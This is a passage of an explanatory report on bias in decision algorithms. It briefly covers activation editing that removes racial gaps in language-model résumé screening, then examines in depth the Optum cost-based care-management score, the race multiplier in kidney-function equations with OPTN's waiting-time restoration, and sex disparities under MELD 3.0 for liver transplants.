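3. Find the midpoint *b* between the two groups along that direction.
4. When the model reads a real résumé, move its internal values *v* to the midpoint.

For a single attribute, the last step is

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u,

where ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far *v* lies along the direction. If one group averages 2 and the other 6, the midpoint is 4, and a résumé at 5 moves to 4. So does every other résumé, which leaves the model with no difference between applicants along that direction. The edit applies to every layer of the network.

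In four open models, this intervention usually reduced the gaps to under 1 percentage point and always to below 2.5, including in realistic prompts where instructions had failed. It also reduced a preference for applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Because the researchers had found the direction for race using other texts, this result suggests that the college names affected decisions partly by signalling race, and not only through prestige or location.

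The edit modestly lowered scores on a general knowledge test, by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points depending on the model. It also requires access to the model's internal values, so employers who use a closed model over the internet would have to rely on the developer to apply it.

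## The algorithm that chose patients for extra care

Many US hospitals and insurers rank patients with a commercial score to decide who gets extra help managing serious illness. One widely used score tended to rank Black patients below White patients who were equally ill, even though race was not an input. The researchers who discovered this had the inputs, the target, the scores and a record of what later happened to the patients. No outsider had the equivalent information for Amazon's résumé tool.

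### How patients got into the programme

A care-management programme gives people with complex health needs additional primary care appointments and dedicated nurses who help coordinate their treatment. The programme is expensive, so a hospital can offer it to only a few patients.

Ideally, a hospital would choose the patients whom the programme would help most, but it would then have to estimate how each patient would fare with and without it. Health systems avoid this difficult problem by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, so they only have to predict need. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined one of the largest commercial scores used for this purpose. They cite an industry estimate that all scores of this type together cover about 200 million people in the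 United States each year.

Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* noted that the article did not name the score. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, which the health insurance group UnitedHealth sells through its subsidiary Optum.

Obermeyer and colleagues studied primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. All were insured under contracts that made the hospital bear some of the financial risk of their care. Each patient had a risk score, and the hospital automatically identified those above the 97th percentile for enrolment in the extra-care programme. For those above the 55th percentile, it gave the patient's primary care doctor information from the records and asked whether the patient would benefit.

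The researchers compared patients who identified as Black with patients who identified as White and no other race. The figures below are averages per patient-year (one patient's data for one calendar year), except for the number of patients.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 6,079 | 43,539 |
| Age | 48.6 | 51.3 |
| Percentile of risk score | 52 | 50 |
| Active chronic conditions | 1.90 | 1.20 |
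| Cost of care | $8,442 | $7,540 |
| Outpatient visits | 4.31 | 4.94 |
| Emergency visits | 0.35 | 0.19 |

The score's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs. The developer deliberately left out race. The algorithm was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year.

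### Equal scores, unequal illness

Black patients had slightly higher scores on average but were also much sicker, so the researchers compared Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

Clinical measurements confirmed the difference. At the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using results from other studies, Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that gaps of this size imply a 7.6% difference in mortality for blood pressure and a 30% difference for HbA1c.

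The researchers then compared the score with the costs it was built to predict and found almost no racial difference. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Formally, a score *R* is calibrated across race for an outcome *Y* if

E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, White],

where E stands for the average. The score was roughly calibrated when *Y* was cost, but not when *Y* was illness.

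The two results are consistent because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than those with the same specific conditions. Across the hospital as a whole, Black patients cost more on average because they were sicker, so the common summary that less money is spent on Black patients is wrong unless it specifies that the comparison is between equally ill patients.

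With such a spending gap, the score could not be calibrated for both cost and illness. Suppose each chronic condition adds *k* dollars to a patient's yearly cost, and a Black patient costs *g* dollars less than a White patient with the same number of conditions. If a Black patient and a White patient each have an accurately predicted cost of *r*, the White patient has *r*/*k* conditions and the Black patient has (*r* + *g*)/*k*, which is *g*/*k* more. Predicting cost more accurately cannot remove this difference, which disappears only if *g* is zero.

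Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the spending gap. Poorer patients may lack transport or be unable to leave work or children for an appointment, and race and income are correlated in the US. Black patients also have less trust in the health care system, and doctors may treat them differently. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. Spending on Black patients was lower for specialists and inpatient surgery, but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. The study does not measure how much each cause contributed to the gap.

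### Two equally ill patients

An invented example shows how a score can reproduce the spending gap without any information about race. Patients A and B have the same four chronic conditions. A sees specialists regularly and cost $12,000 last year. B often cannot get time off work for appointments and cost $7,000. Suppose that the model has learned this rule:

predicted cost = $1,000 + 0.6 × last year's cost + $800 × number of conditions

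The programme accepts anyone with a predicted cost of at least $10,000.

| | Chronic conditions | Last year's cost | Predicted cost | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 4 | $12,000 | $11,400 | Yes |
| Patient B | 4 | $7,000 | $8,400 | No |
| Patient B, if sicker | 6 | $7,000 | $10,000 | Yes |

If B has the same trouble getting to appointments next year, B may well cost about $8,400, and the predictions would match the bills. But because missed appointments lower the score in the same way as good health, B would need six conditions to be accepted, whereas A would have been accepted with three.

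The rule gives Black and White patients with B's history the same score, but it puts Black patients at a disadvantage as a group because more of them have histories like B's. In written testimony to the US Senate, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) points out that the same problem affects poorer, rural and less-educated patients, and anyone else who gets less care than they need.

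### What the rise from 17.7% to 46.5% means

Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off. A simple comparison of selection rates would therefore have found no disadvantage. To estimate what the share would be without the disparity in health, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation:

1. Take a White patient just above the cut-off and a Black patient just below it.
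2. Compare their numbers of chronic conditions.
3. If the Black patient has more, swap the two.
4. Repeat until the Black and White patients at the cut-off are equally ill.

At the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The article's abstract calls this an increase in "the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help", which is easily misread as the percentage of Black patients who are selected. The figures also describe everyone the score would automatically identify, many of whom never enrolled, as only 1.3% of the sample did.

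The simulation measures the disparity better than it forecasts the effect of an improved score. It used the illnesses recorded in the year after scoring, which would not be available when a model scored patients. It also replaced White patients only with Black patients, so a very ill White patient below the cut-off could not move up. When the researchers trained a model to predict chronic conditions, 26.7% of the patients it selected were Black, well below the simulation's 46.5%.

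### Changing the target

That model was one of three the researchers trained in the same way to predict different outcomes: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. None used race as an input. The researchers trained the models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table shows what share of each outcome the patients at or above the 97th percentile accounted for.

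| Target | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of selected patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The selected patients accounted for a 41% larger share of all chronic conditions and a 27% smaller share of all spending than those selected by total cost. Their share of avoidable costs hardly changed. The three models selected many of the same patients, but small differences in accuracy came with large differences in who was selected.

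After finishing this work, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the inputs and the training method but replaced future cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

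This is strong evidence that the target caused most of the disparity, because little else changed. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the researchers measured it in chronic conditions and had included health in the new target. The trial also used stored records. Obermeyer and colleagues hoped to include the improvements in a future version of the product, but the trial does not show that any hospital received that version.

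A later method is meant to detect a biased target before anyone builds a full model. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to compress and reconstruct patients' records, and estimated how much data it needed to do this for Black patients and for White patients. The two estimates should be about equal if a target selects similar patients from both groups. They tried the method on 1,024 records from a health claims dataset, using the same three targets as Obermeyer and colleagues.

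The estimates differed by 0.47 on a base-2 logarithmic scale between the Black and White patients with high total costs, a factor of about 1.4 in the amount of data (2^0.47). They did not differ significantly between the Black and White patients with many chronic conditions. The method can indicate that a target selects different kinds of patients from each group, but similarity between the groups does not prove that a target measures need.

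### Reliance on race or a badly chosen target

Changing only the race on a patient's record could not have changed the score, but the inputs contained information related to race. If the model had used only the number of illnesses each patient had, it would have overestimated Black patients' costs because of the spending gap. Its predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, so it must have used other inputs to predict who would cost less.

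Past spending is the most likely of these. It predicts future spending for people of any race, so the model could predict spending without inferring who was Black. Obermeyer and colleagues did not test whether the model also used combinations of procedures, medicines and other inputs as proxies for race.

The evidence therefore points to a biased target. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide to AI for clinicians, also places the fault in the label (another word for the target) rather than the mathematics. Excluding race from the model's inputs did not prevent the disparity because, as in the invented hiring example, the model accurately predicted a quantity that already reflected unequal treatment.

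### Whether cost can be a legitimate target

There are good reasons to predict cost. The hospital bore some of the financial risk, and one aim of care management is to save money. Claims data record cost reliably, whereas no single number measures health. Predicting cost was standard across the industry when the study appeared. The Society of Actuaries had compared the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost, and non-profit hospitals, universities and government agencies had built similar ones. Risk scores also help set payments to insurers, for which expected cost is a natural target.

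Total cost is a weaker choice for selecting patients, even if the only aim is to save money. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care-management programmes do not reduce costs overall, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. They mainly prevent sudden deteriorations that put patients in hospital, so a hospital that wants to save money has more reason to predict avoidable cost. In the comparison of targets, patients selected by the avoidable-cost model accounted for more of the avoidable costs than those selected by the total-cost model, and more of them were Black.

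Even avoidable cost does not measure how much the programme would help. A patient may have expensive emergencies that no nurse could prevent. None of the three models estimated how much the programme would help each patient, so all three depended on the assumption that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most.

Obermeyer told the Senate that a developer whose algorithm predicts cost should not be able to claim that it predicts "health risks" or "health needs", and that many developers were doing so. He does not propose a ban on predicting cost, but under such a rule hospitals would at least know what an algorithm predicts when they buy it.

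### Keeping the target but removing past spending

Another possible remedy is to keep cost as the target and remove inputs that reflect access to care. If the rule in the example had used only the number of conditions, patients A and B would have had the same score.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained cost models on synthetic records released by Obermeyer and colleagues, and the model with fewer inputs did better in this way than the larger one. Omitting inputs can therefore offset part of a target's bias when developers have no better target to train on.

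The consulting firm Milliman reported a similar result for its own product. *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias* (Rode and Leida, 2020) examines two models that predict cost from diagnoses and demographic data. The models do not use past costs and make little use of past procedures. The study compared 135,247 Black patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65, with an equal number of White Medicare patients of similar ages. In the top 3% of one model's scores, Black patients had an average of 21.5 chronic conditions and White patients had 21.7. Across 10,000 random redraws of the sample, the difference never exceeded 5%.

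Rode and Leida suggest that leaving out past costs helped to prevent bias, but the makeup of their sample may also explain the result. Black and White patients had almost the same number of chronic conditions, 9.4 and 9.3, and Black patients cost about 7% more, so the sample showed no sign of the spending gap that caused the problem in the 2019 study. A model that used past costs might have passed the same test, and Rode and Leida did not report trying one. Their result shows that a score trained on cost does not produce the disparity in every population, but it is weak evidence that removing past costs prevents it.

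### Whether illness counts are biased too

A chronic condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. If people see doctors less often, more of their illnesses will be missing from the count. Rode and Leida acknowledge that their analysis cannot detect unrecorded diagnoses, and that these may be more common in one racial group than in another.

This problem probably strengthens the finding that Black patients were sicker at equal scores. Black patients in the 2019 study made fewer outpatient visits, so the records may have missed more of their illnesses, and the true difference would then be larger than the measured one. The direction of the error is uncertain, because Black patients also visited emergency departments more often, and doctors record diagnoses there too. The blood tests and blood pressure readings give the finding some independent support because they do not depend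 on a recorded diagnosis, although a patient has to attend a clinic to have them.

The problem matters more for the remedy, because a model trained on recorded illnesses will tend to give low scores to people whose illnesses doctors have missed, just as a model trained on cost gives low scores to people who receive little care. A simple count also gives mild and severe conditions equal weight. The number of chronic conditions is probably a less biased target than total cost, but it is still an imperfect measure of need. A hospital could check it against test results, or against thorough examinations of a smaller group of patients.

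### Optum's response and the doctors' decisions

UnitedHealth said the researchers had confirmed that its model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", the Star Tribune reported. This is correct and consistent with the researchers' own explanation of the disparity. Optum disagreed about how hospitals used the score. In a statement quoted by Morse in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, the company called the study's conclusions "misleading". It said the cost model was only one of many pieces of information used to select patients, the most important being the doctor's knowledge of the patient.

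Obermeyer and colleagues had already examined whether human judgement corrected the score. Of the patients who actually enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The researchers then simulated other ways of choosing the same number of patients:

| How the programme chose patients | Black share of those enrolled |
|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions among patients with similar scores | 26.9% |
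| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions | 29.2% |

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. This may overstate the correction, because the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.83). Enrolment also depended on more than medical judgement, including which practice a patient attended and whether they lived in a nursing home. The comparison therefore cannot isolate the doctors' contribution, but it provides little evidence that their knowledge of patients made up for the score's bias.

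### Use of cost-based scores since 2019

On 25 October 2019, New York's financial services and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. They asked the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it, according to the Star Tribune. Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker also wrote to major insurance companies, and Obermeyer later said their letters had "a great impact".

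He nevertheless told the Senate in February 2024 that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today". He is well placed to know, as a leading researcher on the subject who has worked with federal regulators and state attorneys general. But he named no products and gave no figures, so his testimony does not establish whether Impact Pro still predicted cost or how many patients such scores affected. In *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, a June 2026 podcast episode from the US health policy organisation KFF, he discussed how far the industry had come since the study.

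A survey of more than 2,400 hospitals, reported by the trade news site Healthcare Dive, found that many were not adequately checking their AI models for bias and accuracy. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI*, argues that health systems are adopting AI faster than they are developing ways to detect unequal effects, while the federal government is narrowing its requirements. If hospitals are not checking their models, some may still be using scores trained on cost without knowing that these can underestimate Black patients' needs.

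Obermeyer proposes testing what a score predicts, without inspecting how it works. Developers would state the target openly, and an independent evaluator would compare the predictions with that target on new data, overall and for each protected group. Public insurance programmes could require this before paying for a product. The proposal depends on developers stating the target honestly, because the 2019 score would have passed a test of how well it predicted cost. Obermeyer disclosed that he had co-founded Dandelion Health, a company that offers such evaluations for free with funding from two foundations.

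## Kidney and liver transplant waiting lists

Doctors and statisticians openly wrote race or sex into the formulas behind US transplant waiting lists, whereas the developer of the extra-care score left race out of its inputs. In 2022 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which governs the US transplant system, barred a race term from the estimates of kidney function that determine who can start waiting. About a year later, in 2023, it added a sex term to the score that ranks liver patients.

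These formulas are public, and anyone can work them out on a calculator. People chose to include race or sex, and statisticians estimated the size of each term from patient data. The older kidney equation contained an explicit multiplier for race, so readers could see that it used race without needing a paired audit.

### A multiplier for Black patients

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) measures how much blood the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring it directly is slow, so doctors usually estimate it from the level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle, in the blood. Creatinine builds up when the kidneys fail, but muscular people also produce more of it, so two people with the same creatinine level can have different GFRs.

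The equations therefore adjust for age and sex, and from 1999 they also adjusted for race. Black participants in the underlying studies had higher measured filtration rates on average than other participants of the same age, sex and creatinine level, and the usual explanation was that Black people had more muscle. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) traces the adjustment to studies with few Black participants and a false theory about creatinine levels.

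Muscle does not seem to explain the whole difference. Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021) looked for a way to estimate GFR equally well without using race in 1,248 adults with chronic kidney disease. Estimates based on creatinine still differed systematically between Black and other participants after the researchers accounted for many other influences on creatinine. The multiplier thus represented an average difference that nobody had fully explained, and doctors applied it to everyone recorded as Black, however muscular they were.

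The most widely used version dates from 2009. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 mg/dL, it is

estimated GFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black.

### The threshold of 20

*Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*, a review of the evidence, notes that patients in the US can start to accumulate waiting time for a transplant once their GFR falls to about 20. Waiting time raises a patient's priority, and the average wait for a kidney is three to five years, which is why a multiplier of 1.159 mattered so much.

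For a 54-year-old White man with a creatinine level of 3.6, the equation estimates kidney function at about 18, which is low enough for him to start waiting for a transplant. For a Black man of the same age and creatinine level, it multiplies that 18 by 1.159, which gives about 20.9, too high for him to start waiting.

The Black man qualifies only when his estimate before the multiplier falls to 20 / 1.159, or about 17.3. If his kidneys lose 2 units of GFR a year, he starts waiting about 16 months later than a White man with the same test results. Patients who start dialysis accumulate waiting time regardless of their estimate, so the multiplier mainly delayed people who had not yet started dialysis.

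### The equation without race

In July 2020, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force to reconsider the race term. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, a review for pharmacists, describes how the task force compared the alternatives on six criteria, including accuracy, consequences for care and whether laboratories could easily adopt them. The task force recommended that all US laboratories immediately switch to a new equation, published in 2021.

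The new equation's developers removed the multiplier and re-estimated the other terms, which still include age and sex, using data from everyone together. Both men in the example now get an estimate of 19.2, so both can start waiting.

The developers compared the equations with directly measured GFR in 4,050 people, 14.3% of them Black. The table shows the median error in units of GFR.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
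|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The 2009 equation overestimated Black participants' kidney function in this sample, so its multiplier was too large. Leaving the multiplier out caused an underestimate nearly twice as large. The 2021 equation's errors are similar in size for both groups but in opposite directions, so the difference between the groups' errors grew from 3.2 units to 7.5.

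These medians cover people with a wide range of kidney function, and the equations differ less for people close to the threshold. With every equation, at least 85% of the estimates in each group are within 30% of the measured value.

### Objections to removing race

The main objection to removing race is that it makes the estimates less accurate for Black patients. Physician's Weekly quotes a finding that the 2009 equation without its multiplier "underestimates the GFR and reduces accuracy for Black persons". The task force limited this loss of accuracy by choosing the refitted equation. For a waiting list, an estimate that is too low also harms the patient less than one that is too high, because the patient can start waiting sooner.

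That reply does not help the other patients, whose kidney function the new equation overestimates. A 54-year-old White man whose estimate would have been 19 under the 2009 equation now gets about 20.2 and has to wait until his kidneys deteriorate a little further. The new equation therefore spreads the error more evenly but does not eliminate it.

Measuring the protein cystatin C in the blood, as well as creatinine, can reduce the error. The kidneys filter out both, but the level of cystatin C depends less on muscle. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a 2024 review that pooled earlier studies, found that equations using both had an average error of 1.8 units in Black and non-Black participants alike. The figure for Black participants is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval about 9 units wide.

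*Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, a study of patients in England with moderate kidney disease, also found no evidence that the accuracy of equations using cystatin C differed between ethnic groups. The 2021 creatinine-only equation was less accurate for Black than for White participants. However, removing the multiplier from the older equations did not significantly reduce their accuracy for Black participants, which suggests that a multiplier estimated in the US may not suit Black patients elsewhere.

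Another objection is that a new equation can change a patient's prescription even if their health has not changed, because doctors reduce the dose of many drugs when the kidneys work poorly. Suppose doctors halve the dose of a drug when a patient's GFR is below 30. A 54-year-old Black man whose estimate was 32 under the 2009 equation now has an estimate of about 29, so he gets half the dose. A White man of the same age whose estimate was 29 now has an estimate of about 31, so he gets the full dose. If the older estimates were right, the first man now gets too little of the drug and the second too much.

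But the older estimates of kidney function were too high for Black patients on average, so some patients may have been given too much medicine. Many drug labels base doses on an even older formula, Cockcroft–Gault, which never included race. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a coalition of US pharmacy organisations called for a nationwide move to race-free estimates in decisions about medicines.

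### Giving back lost waiting time

The OPTN required race-free estimates for new registrations from mid-2022, but this did not help Black patients who had already joined the list late. In December 2022, its board unanimously approved a further policy, which took effect on 5 January 2023. According to *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*, a page from HRSA, the US government agency that oversees the network, hospitals had to review their lists and backdate the waiting time of Black candidates whom the older calculation had disadvantaged.

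Suppose a Black patient started dialysis in December 2020, and a blood test from March 2019 gives an estimate of 19 without the multiplier. Once the hospital submits the old test, the patient's waiting time runs from March 2019 instead of December 2020, a gain of 21 months.

The OPTN (2024) reported that, by 4 January 2024, all 230 active kidney programmes had confirmed completing the review. The median gain in waiting time was 1.7 years, and three quarters of the candidates gained 2.9 years or less. Of the candidates with restored time, 2,709 had received a kidney from a deceased donor and 158 from a living donor.

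Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues later examined the records of 181,314 kidney candidates, 31.1% of them Black. HealthDay reports that 21,119 candidates gained time between January 2023 and June 2025, a total of 51,061 years. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that 7,484 of them received a kidney during the study period. That number overstates the policy's effect, because many of them would have had a transplant anyway.

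The change in the transplant rate is a better measure. Among Black candidates, the rate rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings just after the policy began (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0), ConsultantLive reports. It then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 listings each month. At that pace, the decline would have cancelled more than half of the initial rise by June 2025. Some decline is expected from a one-off credit, because the patients it moves to the top of the list soon get transplants and leave. ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* also reports that, according to experts, Black patients still face barriers to getting on the list.

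*Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*, an analysis by the national transplant registry (SRTR), found a higher transplant rate among Black candidates but no difference in deaths on the waiting list.

The transplant rate for other candidates did not change significantly. L. Ebony Boulware, a doctor who was not involved in Khazanchi's study, wrote that the findings suggest the policy "did not harm individuals of other races". But when the number of kidneys is fixed, moving one person up the list moves someone else down. Total transplants were growing during the study, which could have hidden a small loss spread across many people.

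Fewer than one in three Black candidates gained any waiting time. Some had never had a kidney test before their kidneys failed, so there was no delay to correct. Others probably gained none because hospitals could not find the evidence. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* describes a transplant centre where 274 Black patients were eligible for restored time but only 109 received it. The centre lacked the necessary laboratory records for 104 of the other 165. Of the rest, 26 had already had a transplant, 26 had left the list and 9 had died.

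### Why the liver score underrated women

Livers go to the sickest patients first. The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, or MELD, estimates a patient's risk of dying within about three months, and a higher score means higher priority. The original version, which the US adopted for its waiting list in 2002, was

MELD = 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 ln(INR) + 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 6.43,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Bilirubin is a pigment that a healthy liver removes from the blood, and INR measures how slowly the blood clots. Creatinine is there because failing kidneys make death from liver disease more likely. A 2016 version, MELD-Na, added the level of sodium in the blood.

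None of these versions included sex, but their use of creatinine made them less accurate for women. Women have less muscle on average, so a woman tends to have less creatinine in her blood than a man whose kidneys work equally well. The 2021 kidney equation gives a woman with a creatinine level of 1.2 about the same GFR as a man of her age with 1.5, but the original MELD gave the man about 2.1 more points (9.57 × ln(1.5 / 1.2)).

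The extra-care score had a biased target, but MELD predicted death, which is close to what doctors wanted to know. MELD was flawed because one of its inputs measured kidney function less accurately for women.

Women on the liver list were 8.6% more likely than men to die waiting and 14.4% less likely to receive a liver from a deceased donor, according to research reported by Healio (2022). Julie Heimbach, a transplant surgeon, told a meeting that creatinine was the main cause. Height and the extra points given for liver cancer, which is more common in men, also contributed.

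Sources disagree about whether women were at a disadvantage before MELD. *GEMA-Na and MELD 3.0 severity scores to address sex disparities* states that MELD created disparities where none had existed. *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents* cites evidence that women's transplant rate was 9% below men's before MELD and 14% below under it.

### Points for women in MELD 3.0

Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere developed a new version, MELD 3.0, which the OPTN's board approved unanimously in June 2022, as Stanford Medicine (2022) reported. It came into use on 13 July 2023. With its terms grouped by blood test, the formula in RxToDose's *MELD Score Calculator* is

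MELD 3.0 = 6 + (11.14 − 1.83*a*) ln(creatinine) + 1.85*a* + (4.56 − 0.24*s*) ln(bilirubin) + 0.82*s* + 9.09 ln(INR) + 1.33 for women,

where *a* is 3.5 minus the level of albumin, a protein made by the liver, and *s* is 137 minus the sodium level. The inputs also have limits, which Merck Manuals' *MELD 3.0 Score Including Serum Albumin* lists. Creatinine counts as 1 if it is lower than that and as 3 if it is higher, whereas the previous upper limit was 4.

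A woman now scores 1.33 points higher than a man with the same test results. But a woman usually has less creatinine than a man whose kidneys work equally well. Suppose a man and a woman both have a bilirubin of 4, an INR of 1.8, a sodium of 132 and an albumin of 3, but his creatinine is 1.5 and hers is 1.2.

| Score | Man | Woman | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELD-Na | 25.1 | 23.3 | 1.8 |
| MELD 3.0 without the sex term | 25.2 | 22.9 | 2.3 |
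| MELD 3.0 | 25.2 | 24.2 | 1.0 |

Without the sex term, the new formula would have widened the gap between these two patients, because it gives creatinine more weight. The 1.33 points more than offset this but do not close the gap. A fixed number of points can only correct the average error. With an albumin level of 1.5, creatinine would count for less, and the final gap would be only about 0.3 points. If both patients had a creatinine level below 1, the formula would treat their creatinine as equal, and the woman would be 1.33 points ahead.

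There are other possible corrections besides adding sex to the score. Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues (2026), in *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation*, suggest giving creatinine less weight or replacing it with estimated GFR, a measure of kidney function. GEMA-Na, a rival score, already uses an estimate of kidney function instead of creatinine. Such an estimate still depends on sex, but uses it to interpret the blood test rather than to add points at the end.

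The answer to the sex question is less straightforward for transgender patients than for most others. Duong, Huynh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reply* that the OPTN created a separate field called "Sex for the Purposes of Adult MELD Calculation". A patient recorded as male at birth who takes feminising hormones, for example, can be entered as female. The sex term in MELD is supposed to reflect the body's effect on creatinine, and hormones can change muscle mass.

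### Transplants and deaths since 2023

Before its adoption, the evidence for MELD 3.0 came from old records and simulations. *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents* found that the new score moved 15% of women and 4% of men into more accurate risk categories. Its overall accuracy hardly changed, as it correctly ranked which of two patients would die sooner 86.9% of the time, compared with 86.2% for MELD-Na. *The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease 3.0*, a critical letter responding to the developers' study, is subtitled "An Update Without Proven Accuracy".

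*MELD 3.0 and PELD-CR 12 Month Monitoring Report* (Plasencia, 2025) compared the year before the change with the year after it. The figures cover candidates aged 12 and over, and the first two rows are rates per 100 years spent waiting.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplants | 78.7 | 112.0 | 92.4 | 108.9 |
| Deaths, or removals because the patient was too sick | 19.5 | 20.6 | 16.9 | 17.2 |
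| Median score at transplant | 29 | 28 | 27 | 27 |

Women's transplant rate went from 15% below men's to 3% above it, though the 3% difference could be due to chance. Men's rate also rose, because the total number of transplants grew. The rate of deaths and removals did not change significantly for either sex and remained significantly higher for women.

Women got many more transplants but were no less likely to die per year of waiting, partly because they spent less time waiting. The share of candidates who died or were removed from the list fell from 8.8% to 7.7% for women and from 7.4% to 6.9% for men, so the gap between the sexes shrank from 1.4 percentage points to 0.8.

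A study described in UPMC's *MELD 3.0* (2025) points the same way. It followed adults for 90 days after they joined the list.

| Within 90 days | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received a transplant | 46.0% | 50.6% | 51.7% | 53.8% |
| Survived | 91.5% | 92.1% | 93.6% | 93.2% |

Both gaps narrowed by nearly half but remained statistically significant. Allison Kwong, who helped develop MELD 3.0, was more positive in AASLD's *Updated Model Reduces Liver Transplant Disparities for Women*. In her study, the share of women who died or became too sick within 90 days fell from 14.4% to 9.1%, and she said transplant rates and deaths on the list were now "the same" for men and women. The OPTN's figures support this for transplants but not for deaths.

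Di Napoli and colleagues conclude the opposite, that MELD 3.0 failed to close the survival gap, but their results do not justify so strong a conclusion. Survival to 180 days fell from 92.9% to 92.3% for women and from 93.9% to 92.8% for men, so the gap narrowed from about 1 percentage point to about half a point. The 16.28% higher risk for women that they emphasise is an average over both periods, so it cannot show whether the gap changed. They also say each period lasted 443 days, but the dates they give span about 324 days before the change and 417 after it.

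### The effect of height

*Sex and body size disparities under MELD 3.0* (Tanaka, Shane and Lai, 2025) studied 60,159 adults on the liver waiting list between February 2020 and September 2024. Before MELD 3.0, a woman's odds of receiving a transplant on a given day were 0.86 times a man's. The new score multiplied this ratio by 1.36 at first and by 1.18 after three months. The later figure put women roughly level with men (0.86 × 1.18 ≈ 1.01).

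The improvement then faded. By the end of the study, the researchers' model estimated the multiplier at 0.81, and ConsultantLive's *Liver Transplant Access in the MELD 3.0 Era* says the odds had returned to their earlier level. This is hard to reconcile with the UPMC study, whose data suggested that the gap was still narrowing in the second half of the first year. Tanaka and colleagues had only about 14 months of data after the change, and an estimate for the end of a fitted trend is less certain than an average over the whole period.

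They also found that the difference in transplant rates between men and women disappeared once they adjusted for height. A large donor's liver may not fit into a small patient, so surgeons decline more of the livers offered to short people. This affects women more often, but very small men have the same problem and get no extra points under MELD 3.0.

Plasencia's figures also show that shorter candidates still receive transplants at a lower rate than taller ones. For candidates no taller than 150 cm, the transplant rate rose from 68.4 to 88.5 per 100 years of waiting. For those of at least 176 cm, it rose from 99.5 to 117.6.

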